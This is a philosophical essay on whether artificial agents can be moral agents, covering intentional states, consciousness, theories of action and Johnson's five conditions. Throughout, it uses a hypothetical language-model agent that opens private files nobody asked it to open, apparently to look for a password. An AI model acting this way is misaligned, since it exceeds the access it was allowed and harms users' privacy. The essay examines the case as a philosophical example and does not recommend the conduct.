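# Criteria for moral agency in artificial agents: intentional states, the capacity to act, and whether a mind must be present

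## What it means to ask whether a machine is a moral agent

A moral agent is an agent whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold to moral standards. The ordinary example is a healthy adult human. A storm or a baby can cause harm, but nobody accuses either of wrongdoing. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for several decades about whether a machine could be a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) review that debate in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. They suggest that it began mostly as a place to try out philosophical theories and became more practical as machines that run without step-by-step human control entered transport, finance, healthcare, law and warfare. On their account, its main question is which conditions, if any, are necessary for a machine to count as a moral agent, and which are together sufficient.

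The question is difficult partly because the term "moral agent" is closely related to "agent", "responsible" and "moral patient", and people arguing about machines often shift from one of these terms to another.

### Acting, answering for an act, and mattering

An agent is something that acts, as opposed to something in which events merely happen. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* gives the example that people and dogs act, whereas a tree grows leaves without performing any act. The distinction also applies to human behavior. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has performed an act that others can judge.

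Moral agency requires more than the ability to act. A dog that takes a sausage from the table has acted, and its owner may scold it, but few people would call the dog a thief. For Himma, a moral agent must also be accountable. It has moral duties, which means that moral standards should guide its behaviour and that others may evaluate its behaviour by them.

"Responsible" has several everyday senses. It can refer to an obligation, as when someone says a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one, or to a cause, as when a loose tile is responsible for a leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets both senses aside. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person stands in the right relation to their conduct for others to hold them accountable for it, typically by praising or blaming them. Suppose someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they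 had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but are probably not to blame for it. They are still the kind of being that can deserve blame, so a moral agent can be innocent of a harm it caused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most analyses share three conditions for responsibility in a particular case: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, an ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and freedom to choose the act.

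A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers also say that such a being has moral status or moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if its suffering is bad on its own account, whatever the consequences for others. On the analysis in *Moral status*, a car has no moral status because it has no interests that could go well or badly. Someone who smashes a car may wrong its owner, but not the car.

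Whether moral agents and moral patients (beings that can be wronged) are the same beings depends on one's moral theory. Haksar (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral agents*, reports that for Kantians they coincide, since only persons belong to either class, while utilitarians count every being with feelings as a patient, including animals that are not agents. Haksar doubts that there could be a moral agent that is not also a moral patient, except in a weak sense of "moral agent" that includes robots and corporations. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes the possibility more seriously. If a being must be conscious to be a patient but not to be an agent, a machine might be able to do wrong even though nobody could wrong it.

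Four cases help to keep these distinctions concrete.

- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off again when the room is warm.
- A three-year-old hits her brother.
- A corporation learns that one of its products has a dangerous defect and hides the finding from its customers.
- A language-model agent, which is a program built on a large language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, opens private files in the course of an assigned task. Nobody asked it to open them.

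The thermostat is the easy case. It can cause harm if it fails on a cold night, but it is hard to find anything in it that counts as an act. The girl clearly acts, and she is clearly a moral patient, since her brother would wrong her by hitting back harder. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility, very young children generally lack the capacities for it. By contrast, people readily say that the corporation did wrong and demand that it answer for it, but it has no pains or pleasures beyond those of the people in it. The language-model agent is the hard case because even whether it acts is in dispute.

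### Three definitions of a moral agent

Haksar holds that moral agents are accountable for at least some of their conduct, and that they are open to moral praise and blame because they have moral duties. Semler points out that an entity might have some of these features without the others, and that Haksar leaves it unclear whether a moral agent needs all of them. She finds a similar gap in Watson's 2013 definition, on which moral agents can, to a significant extent, "act effectively and competently in moral matters". Watson also describes moral agents as autonomous and answerable to others, but does not specify whether these traits are part of moral agency or only help an agent act competently. Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", by which she means, roughly, an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions.

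The term "moral agent" covers at least four ideas: having duties, being open to praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters, and being answerable to others. These go together in a normal adult, which is probably why one term has served for all of them, but in other cases they can occur separately. According to Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, MedEthEx, a teaching program in medical ethics, has a high degree of ethical sensitivity and little or no autonomy. It therefore has some moral competence, but it would be odd to blame it for anything. Anderson and Anderson, quoted by Behdadi and Munthe, hold that a machine could do the morally correct thing, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without being responsible for what it did. Other writers in the same review, including Coeckelbergh and Stahl, argue roughly the reverse, that holding a machine responsible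 can serve useful social goals even if the machine is not a moral agent.

We can also say that someone or something has a duty without thinking it could deserve to suffer for failing in it. Haksar observes that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may punish the child if that does some good, but we do not think it would be fair for the child to suffer in hell for killing, as it might be for Stalin. People likewise say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries, though it makes no sense to say that the institution deserves to suffer.

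The three definitions differ on the test cases. Watson's wording does not address these cases directly, so the verdicts in that column are inferences from it.

| Case | Haksar: accountable, with duties, open to praise and blame | Watson: competent in moral matters | Semler: acts from moral reasons and can be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Three-year-old | Not in the full sense, though adults use moral language with her | Hardly | No, since young children do not qualify |
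| Corporation | In a weak sense only, because it has no inner life of its own | Perhaps, if it can reliably recognise and act on its obligations | Open, but lack of consciousness would not be the obstacle |
| Language-model agent | At most in a weak sense, if it has no inner life | Depends on how well it handles moral matters, and on whether autonomy is part of the definition | Open: simple chatbots fail, a more capable system might not |

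In Watson's definition, "competently" has to describe an ability, which a moral agent may decline to use. Otherwise an embezzler who knows what she owes her clients and robs them anyway would not count as a moral agent, and there would be nobody to blame. Likewise, the corporation hid the defect, but that does not show it lacks moral agency. A company that hides a finding because disclosure would damage its reputation seems to have understood what others would think of its conduct.

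People who build machines often use these terms even more loosely. Misselhorn describes an influential classification by James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of "ethical agent". An ethical impact agent is any device with good or bad effects on people, such as a digital watch that reminds its owner of appointments. An implicit ethical agent has certain values built into its construction, like the alarm that warns a pilot when the ground is too close. An explicit ethical agent can recognise and process morally relevant information and use it to make decisions. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and so far only humans qualify. On this scheme the thermostat is an ethical agent of the lowest kind. Misselhorn doubts that devices such as the watch should count as agents at all, because their moral quality lies entirely in how people use them, which seems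 right.

### Intentional states and two kinds of consciousness

Much of the disagreement concerns what has to go on inside a moral agent, and three terms recur in it.

An intentional state is a state that is about something. In Keshet's example, a person sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard". The thought is about the dog, and the person is mistaken if no dog is there. Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are all intentional states. An intention, the state of being set on doing something, is only one kind. Intentional states matter to the theory of action because they supply reasons. Misselhorn illustrates the usual account with a trip to the library, where the reason for going is a desire to read *Anna Karenina* together with a belief that the library has a copy. The three-year-old also has a reason if she wants her toy back and believes that hitting her brother will get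 it.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The pain you feel when you touch a hot stove is an example.

Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, memory and the control of action, whether or not anything is felt. For example, someone who sees on a clock that it is ten to nine can remember the time, tell a colleague and decide to run for the bus. Access and phenomenal consciousness usually occur together, but philosophers separate them by imagining a zombie, a creature that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. Semler describes a zombie that touches a stove, screams and pulls its hand away without feeling pain. She argues that phenomenal consciousness is not necessary for moral agency, though she takes access consciousness to be clearly necessary.

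This makes "Is the machine conscious?" a poor question to ask about the language-model agent without saying which sense of "conscious" is meant. If a file's contents shape the program's next steps, the program has something that at least resembles access consciousness, but it does not follow that there is anything it is like to be the program.

### The standard view and the functionalist view

Behdadi and Munthe sort most of the debate about machines into two positions. According to one, the standard view, a moral agent must have the kind of mental states that human agents have. Its defenders typically require rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness.

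On the functionalist view, moral agency depends on what a system does and how it is organised, with no further inner requirement. Functionalists hold that moral agency consists of behaviour that defenders of the standard view would treat only as evidence of it.

The second name can be confusing, because philosophers of mind also use "functionalism" for a theory of what mental states are. On that theory, a belief is a state with the right causal links to perception, behaviour and other mental states. A person can accept this and still hold that a moral agent must have beliefs. Semler's position fits neither camp, because she requires beliefs, desires and moral understanding, as the standard view does, but does not require that any of them be felt.

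The choice between these views can settle the answer before anyone has examined a machine. Suppose an investigator has a complete record of what the language-model agent did, including every file it opened and every line of text it produced. Someone who thinks that moral agency requires felt experience, and that no computer has any, can conclude that the agent is not a moral agent without reading the record. A functionalist would want to read it, but if the functionalist's conditions are undemanding enough, they will almost certainly conclude that the agent is one.

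Two recent works on language models reach conclusions that depend on what they assume moral competence or responsibility requires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense, but only on the assumption that such competence belongs to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Keshet argues that language models are not fitting subjects of moral responsibility, starting from premises on which responsibility requires states that have meaning for the system itself. Keshet then argues that language models have no such states, but a functionalist would reject the premises before considering any claim about how the models work.

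Haksar notes that people may disagree about whether robots are moral agents because they apply different standards or because they differ about the facts. Some say that robots are not moral agents because they have no inner life. Others reply that moral agency does not require an inner life. Still others agree that it does, but expect that sophisticated robots may one day have one. Progress in engineering and the science of consciousness could in principle settle the dispute between the first and third groups, but it would not persuade the second, who think an inner life is irrelevant.

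Behdadi and Munthe doubt that everyone in the debate is discussing the same concept, and they would rather ask how far machines should take part in practices of responsibility. That may abandon the original question too early, since a definition of moral agency can be criticized like any other definition. It has to count ordinary adults as moral agents, and it ought to explain why we excuse the person having a seizure and go easy on the three-year-old. It also has to suit people's purpose in asking whether something is a moral agent. On Haksar's account, only parts of morality, chiefly the part concerned with what people deserve, presuppose the strict Kantian sense, which requires an inner life. We may need only the weaker sense to tell a company that it ought to recall its product, but we need the strict one to say that the company, or a program, deserves to suffer for what it did.

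## The capacity to act: when a system does something and does not merely behave

A machine must be an agent to be a moral agent, and theories differ widely in what agency requires. Some count a bacterium as an agent. Philosophers of action have mostly started with humans who act intentionally, and Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler agency. A machine might therefore meet one theory's criteria for agency and fail another's, and meeting undemanding criteria may have no moral significance.

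### Bacteria as agents

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde first describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. They expect this description to be uncontroversial, and derive from it three conditions that a system must meet. They hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

A system has individuality if it draws the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a pen form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell, by contrast, builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water around it, whether or not anyone is looking.

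Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of its interaction with the environment. This is harder to define than it looks. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better, because gravity and air resistance dominate the descent of someone who dives off a cliff almost exactly as they dominate the descent of someone who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment:

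dS/dt = F(S, E; K)

dE/dt = G(S, E; K)

Δp = H(S), during some interval T

K stands for all the conditions and constraints on the interaction, and p for some of those conditions. The equations for S and E are symmetrical because the change in each state depends on both. The asymmetry comes from the equation for p, in which the system's own changes alter the conditions. The diver's muscle movements change the conditions from contact with solid ground to free fall, and physics then determines the fall.

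Normativity means that the system regulates its interaction according to a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they are not directed at any goal. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to meet its norm, because the chemical reactions that make it up will stop if it does not find food. When the bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of nutrients, it meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother does not meet all three, because the mother is doing the warming.

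Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, since habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain themselves in the required way. But they exclude most of what engineers call agents, because a system that only optimises a function someone else has fixed does not generate its own norm. The thermostat does not generate its own norm either, since nothing happens to it if the room stays cold. The corporation may meet their criteria better than most robots do, because its departments depend on one another and a company that keeps losing money ceases to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, leave collective agency aside.

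They also admit that the definition is incomplete. Whoever builds the model often decides whether a given change counts as altering a condition or as just another change in a variable.

### Learning from reward

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for an account that is less tied to biology. Having a function is not enough for agency, since a heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but is not an agent. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which an output is an action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with a feature of the environment. For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them palatable comes to peck whenever its visual system registers one.

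The trouble is that an image classifier satisfies these conditions too. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned to output "panda" when an internal pattern correlated with pandas occurs. Its engineers used supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts itself to come closer next time. It seems odd to call such a classifier an agent, and Butlin thinks reinforcement learning has what it lacks. The loop runs as follows:

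1. The program receives the current state of its environment. For a program that plays Atari games, this is the pattern of pixels on the screen.
2. It outputs one of the available actions, such as pushing the joystick to the left.
3. The environment changes, partly as a result of the action. The program receives the new state and a reward, which is a number. Here it is the change in the game score.
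4. The program revises its estimate of how good the action was, and the loop begins again.

A good move may bring no reward for some time, so the program needs a way to give earlier moves credit for later gains. One method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error term:

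R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on future reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose one door in a game gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Another door gives no reward but leads to a chest, and opening the chest gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. When the program first opens the chest, the error is 10, so the estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it takes the door to the chest, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for that door rises to 2.25. The other door's estimate can never exceed 1, so the program will now choose the door with no immediate reward because of the chest behind it.

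Butlin proposes that an agent is a system whose outputs result from a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. AlexNet cannot behave instrumentally in this sense, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A robot does not qualify either if its programmer has written in the route through a maze, because it has learned nothing.

The proposal makes agency depend on history. An engineer could record what a reinforcement learner does in every state and then use supervised learning to train a second program to copy it. Although the two would behave alike, Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because only the original learned from the consequences of its outputs. He accepts the similar result that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. This result is hard to accept if the purpose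 is to decide whom we can hold to account. If the replica's first act were to tell a self-serving lie, few of us would accept its lack of a past as an excuse.

Butlin disagrees with Barandiaran and colleagues about where a norm must come from. For Butlin, a history of learning can give a program a goal even though a designer chose the reward. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the system must have something at stake now, and a game-playing program has nothing at stake in its games. Their point concerns the bacterium's present organisation and not its origin, so it is not answered by replying that evolution also fixed the bacterium's goals from outside.

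*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes a different feature essential, the ability to model what would happen if the agent acted in one way or another. The Atari program seems to lack this ability, because it stores values for actions but no model of what they lead to. Other reinforcement learners do build such a model and look ahead several steps before choosing.

Butlin argued in 2022 that language models are not agents if they are trained only to predict the next word. In such training, the prediction doesn't affect the text that follows, so the model cannot learn to produce a word for the sake of what the word makes possible. A model can learn this through reinforcement learning, which Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats as the basis of agency in artificial systems. On Butlin's account, whether the language-model agent acted when it opened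 the private files depends on its training. It did if it learned to open files because doing so had led to later reward.

### Acting for a reason

We usually explain people's actions by citing their reasons. The dominant theory of how such explanations work goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 paper “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”. Davidson held that an intentional action has a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge.

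Suppose a man comes home at night, wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. His desire alone would give him no more reason to touch the switch than the doorknob, and his belief alone would not move him to act. Together they explain why flipping the switch appealed to him, and they cause his finger to move. The light also alerts a burglar who, unknown to him, is in the house. The man did both things with one movement of his finger, but he only turned on the light intentionally, because he wanted to light the room and had no wish to alert anybody.

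According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes, and he overturned that consensus. His main argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents it, is that we often have several reasons for an action but act on only one of them. A woman who returns a lost wallet may believe both that returning it is right and that there will be a reward. Either reason would justify returning it. If she acted on only one, the difference must be that this reason moved her, which is naturally read as a causal claim.

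Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, draws a related distinction between reasons why someone does something and reasons for which they do it. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping is only a reason why they missed it. If they went to the doctor about constantly oversleeping, it would be a reason for which they acted. A thermostat's wiring and the cold room are together reasons why it turned on the heating, but it did not do so in light of any consideration.

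The causal theory has a well-known difficulty. In a 1973 essay, "Freedom to Act", Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would rid him of them. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They caused the movement and would have given him a reason to let go, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Reasons must cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

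Several philosophers have tried to specify how an agent's reasons must cause an action. One suggestion is that events must follow the agent's plan. This deals with another of Davidson's cases, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the victim to death. It does less for the case of the climber, whose reasons unnerve him and make him loosen his hold before he has made any plan.

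Alfred Mele and others require that an intention directly cause the bodily movement. The climber's case fails this requirement because he had formed no intention to let go, and even if he had, his nervousness would have come between the intention and the movement. But nerve signals and muscle contractions always come between the two, so the requirement needs some way to tell harmless intermediate steps from harmful ones.

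The most promising repair seems to be to require that the agent guide the movement, a condition that John Bishop and others have built into the causal theory. If the climber had wanted to let go slowly, or with only his left hand, the nervous spasm would have been the same, whereas a deliberate movement would have been different, and he could have stopped it halfway. Some cases are still awkward for this view. Suppose a neurologist reads a paralysed patient's intentions and produces the intended movements by stimulating the patient's muscles. The movements follow the intentions at every point, but it is not obvious that the patient is the one moving.

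Causal deviance can occur in machines too. The language-model agent might write out a plan to open the private files, and the plan's length might crash another program, which happens to open them as it fails. The plan caused the files to open, but the agent did not open them. The agent would have opened them if it had issued the command, noticed an error and corrected it.

Some philosophers reject the causal picture altogether. On Elizabeth Anscombe's view, as Leiter Reports (2011) describes it, to act is to exercise a power to move one's body directly and intentionally, not to have one's movements caused by one's beliefs and desires. The climber did not act, because he exercised no such power. But the view offers little help with machines, because to apply it we must already know whether a machine has the power. The causal theory at least gives us particular states and effects to look for,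 which may be why it remains attractive in work on AI. For example, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency by action that is grounded in beliefs and desires, coherent with a model of the world, and causally traceable.

### Agency as a matter of degree

There may be no single line between acting and merely behaving. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions on which systems can score higher or lower, so one system may be more of an agent in some respects and less in others. The other dimensions require at least a minimal degree of goal-directedness. Dung sets a low bar for this, counting a system as having a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does.

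The verdicts on the thermostat and the language-model agent below are inferences from Dung's descriptions.

| Dimension | What raises a system's score | Thermostat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably pursuing certain states; at a higher level, comparing the value of possible outcomes | Barely, as it restores one temperature in one kind of situation | Yes, though perhaps not at the higher level |
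| Autonomy | Starting its own activity; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Runs unprompted but learns nothing | Needs someone to set the task, then continues by itself |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | Some, since it heats the room | Considerable, unless a person must approve each step |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | None | Some, if it has learned to take steps for the sake of later ones |
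| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | None | In dispute |

A plain chatbot scores much lower than the language-model agent. Dung points out that ChatGPT does nothing until someone enters a prompt, and that a model which only produces text relies on people to do anything with that text. Tools partly reduce both limitations, even when the underlying model stays the same.

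The dimension of intentionality corresponds to what philosophers call acting for reasons. Dung reports that Butlin (2023) took reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung thinks this is too quick, because the human brain calculates the outcomes of movements in ways the person is unaware of, and those calculations are not the person's reasons. Dung therefore proposes that beliefs, together with the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, are sufficient for intentional agency, and leaves open whether they are necessary. They should not be necessary if we want to say that a three-year-old hit her brother to get her toy back, since she probably did not reflect on her reason and endorse it first.

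### Do current systems have even basic agency?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency, and argue that current AI systems have none of them. Basic agency is "the capacity for environmentally responsive, goal-directed action", which they say bacteria have. Autonomous agency also requires setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options and reflecting critically on one's values. Moral agency, as in Himma's account, adds accountability.

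They give three main grounds for denying basic agency to current systems. The systems optimise objectives that people specified in advance. Language models respond mechanically to prompts and cannot learn from what happens as they run. And AI systems have no body that engages with an environment of its own.

The claim about learning fits a bare language model much better than a language-model agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that calls the model, runs its tools and tracks the state of the task. The harness repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, without human guidance. If a command fails, the error message becomes part of the model's input at the next step. The agent therefore adapts to its environment during the task, though the model itself may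 not change and the agent need not carry anything over to its next task. Van Duijn and colleagues also see a growing role for learning while a model is in use.

The claim about objectives also needs qualification. Someone gave the language-model agent its task, but nobody told it to open private files. It took that step because of what it found along the way. The agent did not choose its overall goal, but neither did the bacterium. To count the bacterium as an agent and exclude the program, Formosa and colleagues would have to appeal to the bacterium's body or to something like the self-maintenance that Barandiaran and colleagues require. Neither is part of Formosa and colleagues' definition of basic agency as the capacity for responsive, goal-directed action. By that definition, a language-model agent that works through a long task and recovers from its own errors seems to have basic agency.

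Their case against autonomous agency is much stronger. An agent that runs unsupervised for longer shows more independence in carrying out a task, but this does not show that it can question whether the task is worth doing.

### The kind of agency that moral agency needs

Semler accepts that moral agents probably need minimal agency, but argues that they also need intentional agency, because a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons. The burglar case helps explain why. Suppose the man who turned on the light was the burglar's accomplice and meant it as a warning. His movement and its effect on the burglar would have been the same, but now there is something to blame him for. Moral judgement depends on what a person took themselves to be doing and why. Knowing only that a system adjusts its behaviour to reach some state is not enough to distinguish the accomplice from a man who just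 wanted light.

Moral demands cannot influence the conduct of a system that is unable to act for reasons. A bacterium that infects a child is doing well by its own norms. We can kill it, but it makes no sense to ask it to justify itself, because nothing could count for it as a reason to stop.

Moral agency requires the capacity for intentional action, but a blameworthy failure, such as negligence, need not be intentional. Many people would blame a father who forgets his baby in a hot car. He can take his daughter's safety as a reason and act on it, and we blame him for failing to do so on this occasion.

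It is less clear that a moral agent must be an agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, which includes bacteria but excludes most machines. If a robot with beliefs and desires lied to a patient to get a signature, the lie would still be an act even if the robot were wholly indifferent to its own survival. So a machine need not maintain itself as an organism does to do wrong, and the machines excluded by their definition might still be moral agents.

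The three-year-old has intentional agency but is not yet a moral agent, so moral agency must require something more. The language-model agent is harder to judge. Its log might include the line "the password is probably in the private folder", written just before it opened the folder. Davidson's theory would count opening the folder as an intentional action if a belief with that content and a desire for the password caused it in the right way. But a sentence in a log is not by itself a belief, and it is a further question whether any state of the program means something to the program itself.

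## Intentional states as causes of action: Johnson's five conditions and Powers's reply

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers both start from the causal theory of action but disagree about whether a computer could be a moral agent. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that no computer can ever be one, because none can have an intention of the right kind. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, argues that a computer would be one if reasons of its own caused it to harm or benefit someone.

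### Five conditions for an act that others can judge

Johnson takes her list of conditions from an earlier manuscript that she wrote with Powers. Behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral judgement, if it meets all five:

1. There is an agent with an internal state, which consists of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. These are mental states, and one of them must be an "intending to act".
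2. There is an outward, embodied event. The agent moves its body or does something comparable.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect is on a patient, a being that the action can help or harm.

A man who pushes a stranger off a pier meets all five of Johnson's conditions. He wants the stranger out of the way, believes a push will do it, and intends to push. These states make his arms move, and the stranger falls into the water and is hurt. If a gust of wind throws the man against the stranger instead, the fall and the injury may be the same, but the man's intentions did not cause them.

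Johnson thinks that computers easily meet the last four conditions. Changes inside a computer make pixels change on a screen or set another machine going. The result may be morally neutral, as when a computer slightly alters a room's temperature, or grave, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. One might object that all of a computer's states are physical, so nothing separates its "internal" states from its "outward" behaviour. Johnson replies that brains and arms are both physical too, and that we draw the line in computers roughly as we draw it in people.

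This concession is small, because the last four conditions barely distinguish moral agents from simple devices. A thermostat, for example, has an internal state that switches on a heater, and the heater warms whoever is in the room. Johnson calls the first condition the "kingpin" of the debate.

That condition requires mental states, one of which must be an intending to act. Johnson thinks other writers have paid too much attention to mental states in general and too little to the intending. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires. Both think Mary is about to do something reprehensible and want her to stop, and both see a gun within reach. John picks up the gun, aims it at her and pulls the trigger, while Jack forms no intention to stop her and does nothing. Beliefs and desires therefore do not determine what a person does. Johnson attributes the difference to the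 intending, which she traces to human freedom. She concludes that even if we could describe some states of a computer as mental, it would still have no intendings that arise from its freedom.

### Does the first condition assume what it should prove?

According to Johnson, anyone who thinks computers can be moral agents must either replace the traditional account of moral agency or accept it and show that computers meet its conditions. She says she is using the traditional account, not trying to prove that moral philosophy depends on it. She therefore concludes only that if the traditional account is correct, computers are not moral agents.

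The requirement of mental states does not beg the question merely because machines do not meet it. Philosophers accepted it long before computers existed, and it helps to explain why we do not blame people for sneezing and why we ask someone who has done harm what they were thinking.

The claim that machines do fail it is less secure, because "mental" can mean two things. It might describe any state that causes behaviour as a belief, desire or intention does. Some computers might have such states, and we would have to examine them to find out. Or it might describe only the states of a mind like ours. That definition excludes computers from the start, so it gives someone who thinks a machine could have beliefs no reason to change their mind.

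Johnson says that people who credit computers with mental states are using "mental" in an extended sense, and that this blurs the idea of moral agency. But calling the use extended presupposes that the word does not literally apply, which is the point in dispute. She comes close to recognising this problem when she remarks that the language of internal states and outward behaviour is rooted in the mind–body tradition, and that using it "may well beg the question" of whether anything other than a human could be a moral agent. However, she raises this worry about the second and third conditions, which she thinks computers meet, and not about the one she uses to exclude them.

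She also argues that modeling moral thought does not give a computer moral thought. Many models do lack what they model; a simulated fire, for example, burns nothing. But a program that simulates a waiter adding up a bill does add up the bill. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether moral thought is more like fire or more like addition, and Johnson does not say why she would put it with fire.

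The example of John and Jack is a better argument, but it shows only that an intention is something over and above beliefs and desires. Johnson also needs to show that a computer cannot have a separate state that does the same job. Two copies of a planning program might have the same goals and information about the world, yet only one of them might have settled on a plan. Johnson can reply that a settled plan is not an intending, because it does not arise from freedom. In that case, the appeal to freedom is the only part of the first condition that excludes computers.

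Johnson says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's behaviour is or will be undetermined in the way that a human's is. If so, we should suspend judgement, but she concludes that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon raises the related objection that the notion of moral autonomy in Johnson's later co-authored work brings in the dispute about free will, so we would have to settle whether humans are free before we could say anything about machines.

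### Moral entities

Johnson proposes that computers are "moral entities", a status between moral agents and morally neutral objects. She thinks the debate has pushed people into saying either that computers are moral agents or that morality concerns only the humans who use them.

Johnson starts from what artefacts have in common. A search engine turns the words someone types into a list of results. Its designers did not specify every list in advance, but they built it to respond to any input in a certain way. Johnson calls this being "poised to behave" and regards it as a kind of intentionality, because the designers have directed the artefact at some state of the world. This kind of intentionality is very undemanding and does not require a mind, but it excludes natural objects such as a stick, which also turns a push into a movement but was not made to do so.

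Johnson's main example is a landmine. Soldiers lay the mine during a battle, and many years later, with no soldiers nearby, a child playing in the field steps on it and dies. Johnson denies both that the mine acted alone and that it is like a falling rock, to which morality does not apply. The mine exploded because its designer built it to explode under any weight above a certain level and because soldiers put it in that field. None of them intended to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off.

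Johnson therefore finds three kinds of intentionality whenever a person acts with an artefact: the designer's, the artefact's and the user's. We can morally evaluate all three. We can ask whether the designer should have built the mine and whether the soldiers should have laid it. We can also criticise the mine, because it responds to a child as it does to a soldier. A mine that disarmed itself after a year would have spared the child, so its design makes a moral difference even though the mine cannot deserve blame.

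A harder example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one. It learns from its attempts which technique works best on which machine, and eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks this makes no important difference, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn", and people who build or launch something they do not fully understand can be criticised for taking that risk.

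This seems right about the worm, but the worm is a convenient example because it did what its user wanted, which was to break into computers. Likewise, the soldiers wanted the mine to kill whoever stepped on it, so their intentions explain why it exploded. But neither the developers nor the user of the language-model agent wanted it to open private files. Their intentions explain why the program was running and had access to the folder, but not why it opened the folder. Johnson could fairly say that the developers and the user took a risk. That tells us whom to criticise, but it does not show that the program's part in the event was no greater than the mine's.

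Johnson objects on practical grounds that calling computers moral agents is dangerous, because it separates what computers do from the people who make and use them. She thinks it also encourages the belief that technology develops by a logic of its own, and that people who believe this are less likely to intervene. She may well be right, and that is a reason to be careful about how we describe computers, but it doesn't show that they aren't moral agents. Recognising a computer as a moral agent also doesn't excuse the people involved. If a father teaches his teenage son to steal, both can be to blame for the theft.

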